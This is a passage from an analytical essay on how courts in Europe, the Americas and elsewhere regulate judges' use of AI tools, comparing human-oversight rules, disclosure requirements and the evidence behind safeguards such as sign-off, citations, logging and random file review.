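EU data protection law contains a test much closer to effective authority. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that an earlier automated step counts as an automated decision if a lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even though a person has the power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system can satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still produce automated decisions under data protection law. By the same reasoning, a judge who signs whatever a tool recommends may not be making the decision.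 The test addresses the right question, but it has the same problem of proof, because an outsider can hardly establish how much a person's decision depended on the machine.

### Summaries, staff and disclosure in judges' own rules

Many judiciaries have written their own rules. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, promises that AI will support judicial decisions and not replace them, with strict safeguards and robust testing. It guides the senior judges and officials who plan pilots and training. Separate guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, advises against using AI for legal analysis. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate, but checking for accuracy won't reveal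 what a summary has left out.

In the United States, the National Center for State Courts ranks uses of AI by their potential to violate constitutional rights. In the version of its framework that the think tank R Street reproduces, legal research and drafting opinions are moderate risk, and someone must verify their accuracy. Pretrial risk scores are high risk, and a human must make the final decision. The ranking makes sense if it reflects what a defendant can lose, but it is a poor guide to how much each use influences a judge, because a draft or summary may affect a ruling more than a risk score does.

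Canada's rules treat human and machine helpers alike. The Canadian Judicial Council's first guidelines, from 2024, bar judges from delegating decision-making authority to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) notes that the council released an updated version in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued their own guidelines. The equal treatment is sensible, but the 2024 ban protects only formal authority, so a judge can obey it and still sign every memo without reading it.

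Rules for junior staff vary more. The English guidance asks judges to discuss AI with any clerks or assistants who use it in their work. This modest requirement might have helped in New Jersey, where the intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone. California's court rule, which took effect in September 2025, covers staff who use AI for any purpose, but covers judges only when they use it outside their role in deciding cases. A separate standard offers judges guidance on using it in that role. R Street reports that 70 percent of state courts still prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business, though the New Jersey judge's ban did not stop the intern.

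The version of SB 574 that the California Senate passed in January 2026 would bar arbitrators, whom parties appoint to settle a dispute outside court, from delegating decision-making to AI. R Street instead describes the bill as barring judges from doing so.

Parties often won't learn that a court used AI in their case. Under the English guidance, judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Interim guidance issued to US federal courts in July 2025 cautions against delegating decisions to AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose its use. California's rule requires disclosure when a work that a court provides to the public consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one sentence of a generated notice wouldn't have to disclose anything. Lawyers often face stricter rules. For example, the federal court for the Northern District of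 Texas requires them to disclose AI use on the first page of any AI-assisted filing.

Under Brazil's Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in 2025, judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's system must automatically log its use. A losing party may therefore not know that AI helped to write the ruling, though an auditor could find out.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed an appeal judge's use of ChatGPT 3.5 in a case about health care for an autistic child. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached a decision before consulting the chatbot. Herrera (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, reports that the court nevertheless found the judge had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility. The court also stressed that the judiciary's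 governing council should issue clear guidelines.

The court was right to ask whether the judge had decided before consulting the chatbot, but the reply could still influence a judge who had. In the Spanish guilt experiments, many people who had judged correctly on their own moved away from the right answer after seeing wrong advice. A better test would be whether the judge's reasons and orders changed after the chatbot replied, which a draft dated before the reply could show.

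### Green's objection

Ben Green, co-author of several of the risk-score experiments, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt, because the promise of a human reviewer reassures the public, and that when something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the tool. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter making a similar complaint, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

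The experiments on perceived fairness support Green's point about reassurance. The two withdrawn American rulings are also consistent with it, since both judges had a review procedure that seemed adequate as written.

The usual reply is that better design and training can make oversight work, as page citations may have done for students using the Default Assistant. The frequent overrides in the bail records also suggest that people don't simply obey machines. Green could answer that there is much weaker evidence that people reject the advice they should reject.

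The reply seems to work best when the reviewer can check the output against something else, which a judge who has only a summary can't do. Green's objection is therefore strongest for the tools that are meant to save the most reading.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot lower a system's risk category by adding a human reviewer, which removes one of the advantages Green worries about. But the Act still relies on human review for high-risk systems.

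Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to this, suggesting that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but they doubt that European lawmakers would impose that burden. They propose that the technical standards should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI.

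A large court seems able to spare the time for such a trial. The Los Angeles trial took 66 students about four hours each, or 264 hours. The court's attorneys spend roughly 2,000 hours a year on these debt cases, so a trial of the same size would take about 13 percent of one year's reading time, plus the work of preparing the files and answers. A small court couldn't spare that much time, but several small courts could share the results if they used the same tool in much the same way.

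### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Rule-makers and researchers propose many of the same safeguards, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| A judge or clerk signs off | Bail records show frequent overrides, many of them mistaken | Tested for risk scores, with disappointing results |
| The tool cites its sources | Students with the Default Assistant caught most of its errors | Indirect, because the trial didn't compare citations with no citations |
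| The reviewer decides first | Laboratory experiments disagree | Tested, but the benefit is uncertain |
| Staff read a random sample of unflagged files | A calculation shows how many missed cases a sample can rule out | Sound arithmetic, but not a court trial |
| The system keeps logs | The Pakistani logs showed what judges asked for | Shows use, but not influence or better decisions |
| Staff receive training | In Pakistan, it changed how judges used the tool | Tested for use, but not for catching errors |
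| The court tells the parties | Experiments measured how fair people thought a procedure was | No measure of whether parties find errors |

A final sign-off is the most common of these safeguards and one of the weakest on its own. It usefully establishes who is responsible, but it gives the signer no more information. Courts should count it as a safeguard against mistakes only when they know what the signer has read.

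The rules should give more weight to reading randomly selected files, because this measures what happens to files that nobody would otherwise open. A rule could set the highest miss rate a court will accept and derive the sample size from that. Someone would also have to decide in advance what happens if the sample contains too many missed cases. Otherwise, a court that depends on the time savings will be tempted to explain the result away.

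Logs would be more useful if they recorded whether a reviewer opened the cited page before approving a finding. A supervisor could then compare the error rates of reviewers who open citations with those of reviewers who don't. The comparison wouldn't prove that opening citations prevents errors, since careful people may both open more citations and make fewer errors for other reasons, but it would show the supervisor where to investigate. Staff might also start opening citations without reading them once they knew their clicks were logged.

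Having the judge decide first defeats the purpose of a summary, but it suits the Commission's example of a program that compares a finished draft with the file. In the debt case, the judge would read the file and write a ruling, and the program would then flag that the ruling doesn't mention the payment of 3 March 2019. The judge would save no reading time but would get a second chance to notice the date. Courts that want AI to improve accuracy could start with this kind of tool, which the draft rules would already regulate lightly.

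Disclosure would do more if parties received the summary itself, not just a notice that the court had used AI. Suppose a court sent its summary to both sides a week before the judge read it. A tenant facing eviction could point out that it omits a rent payment and attach the receipt. The court would need time to deal with the replies, and people with lawyers would probably make better use of the chance to reply. In a default judgment, the only party likely to reply is the plaintiff, who has no reason to mention, for example, that the claim was filed three months late.
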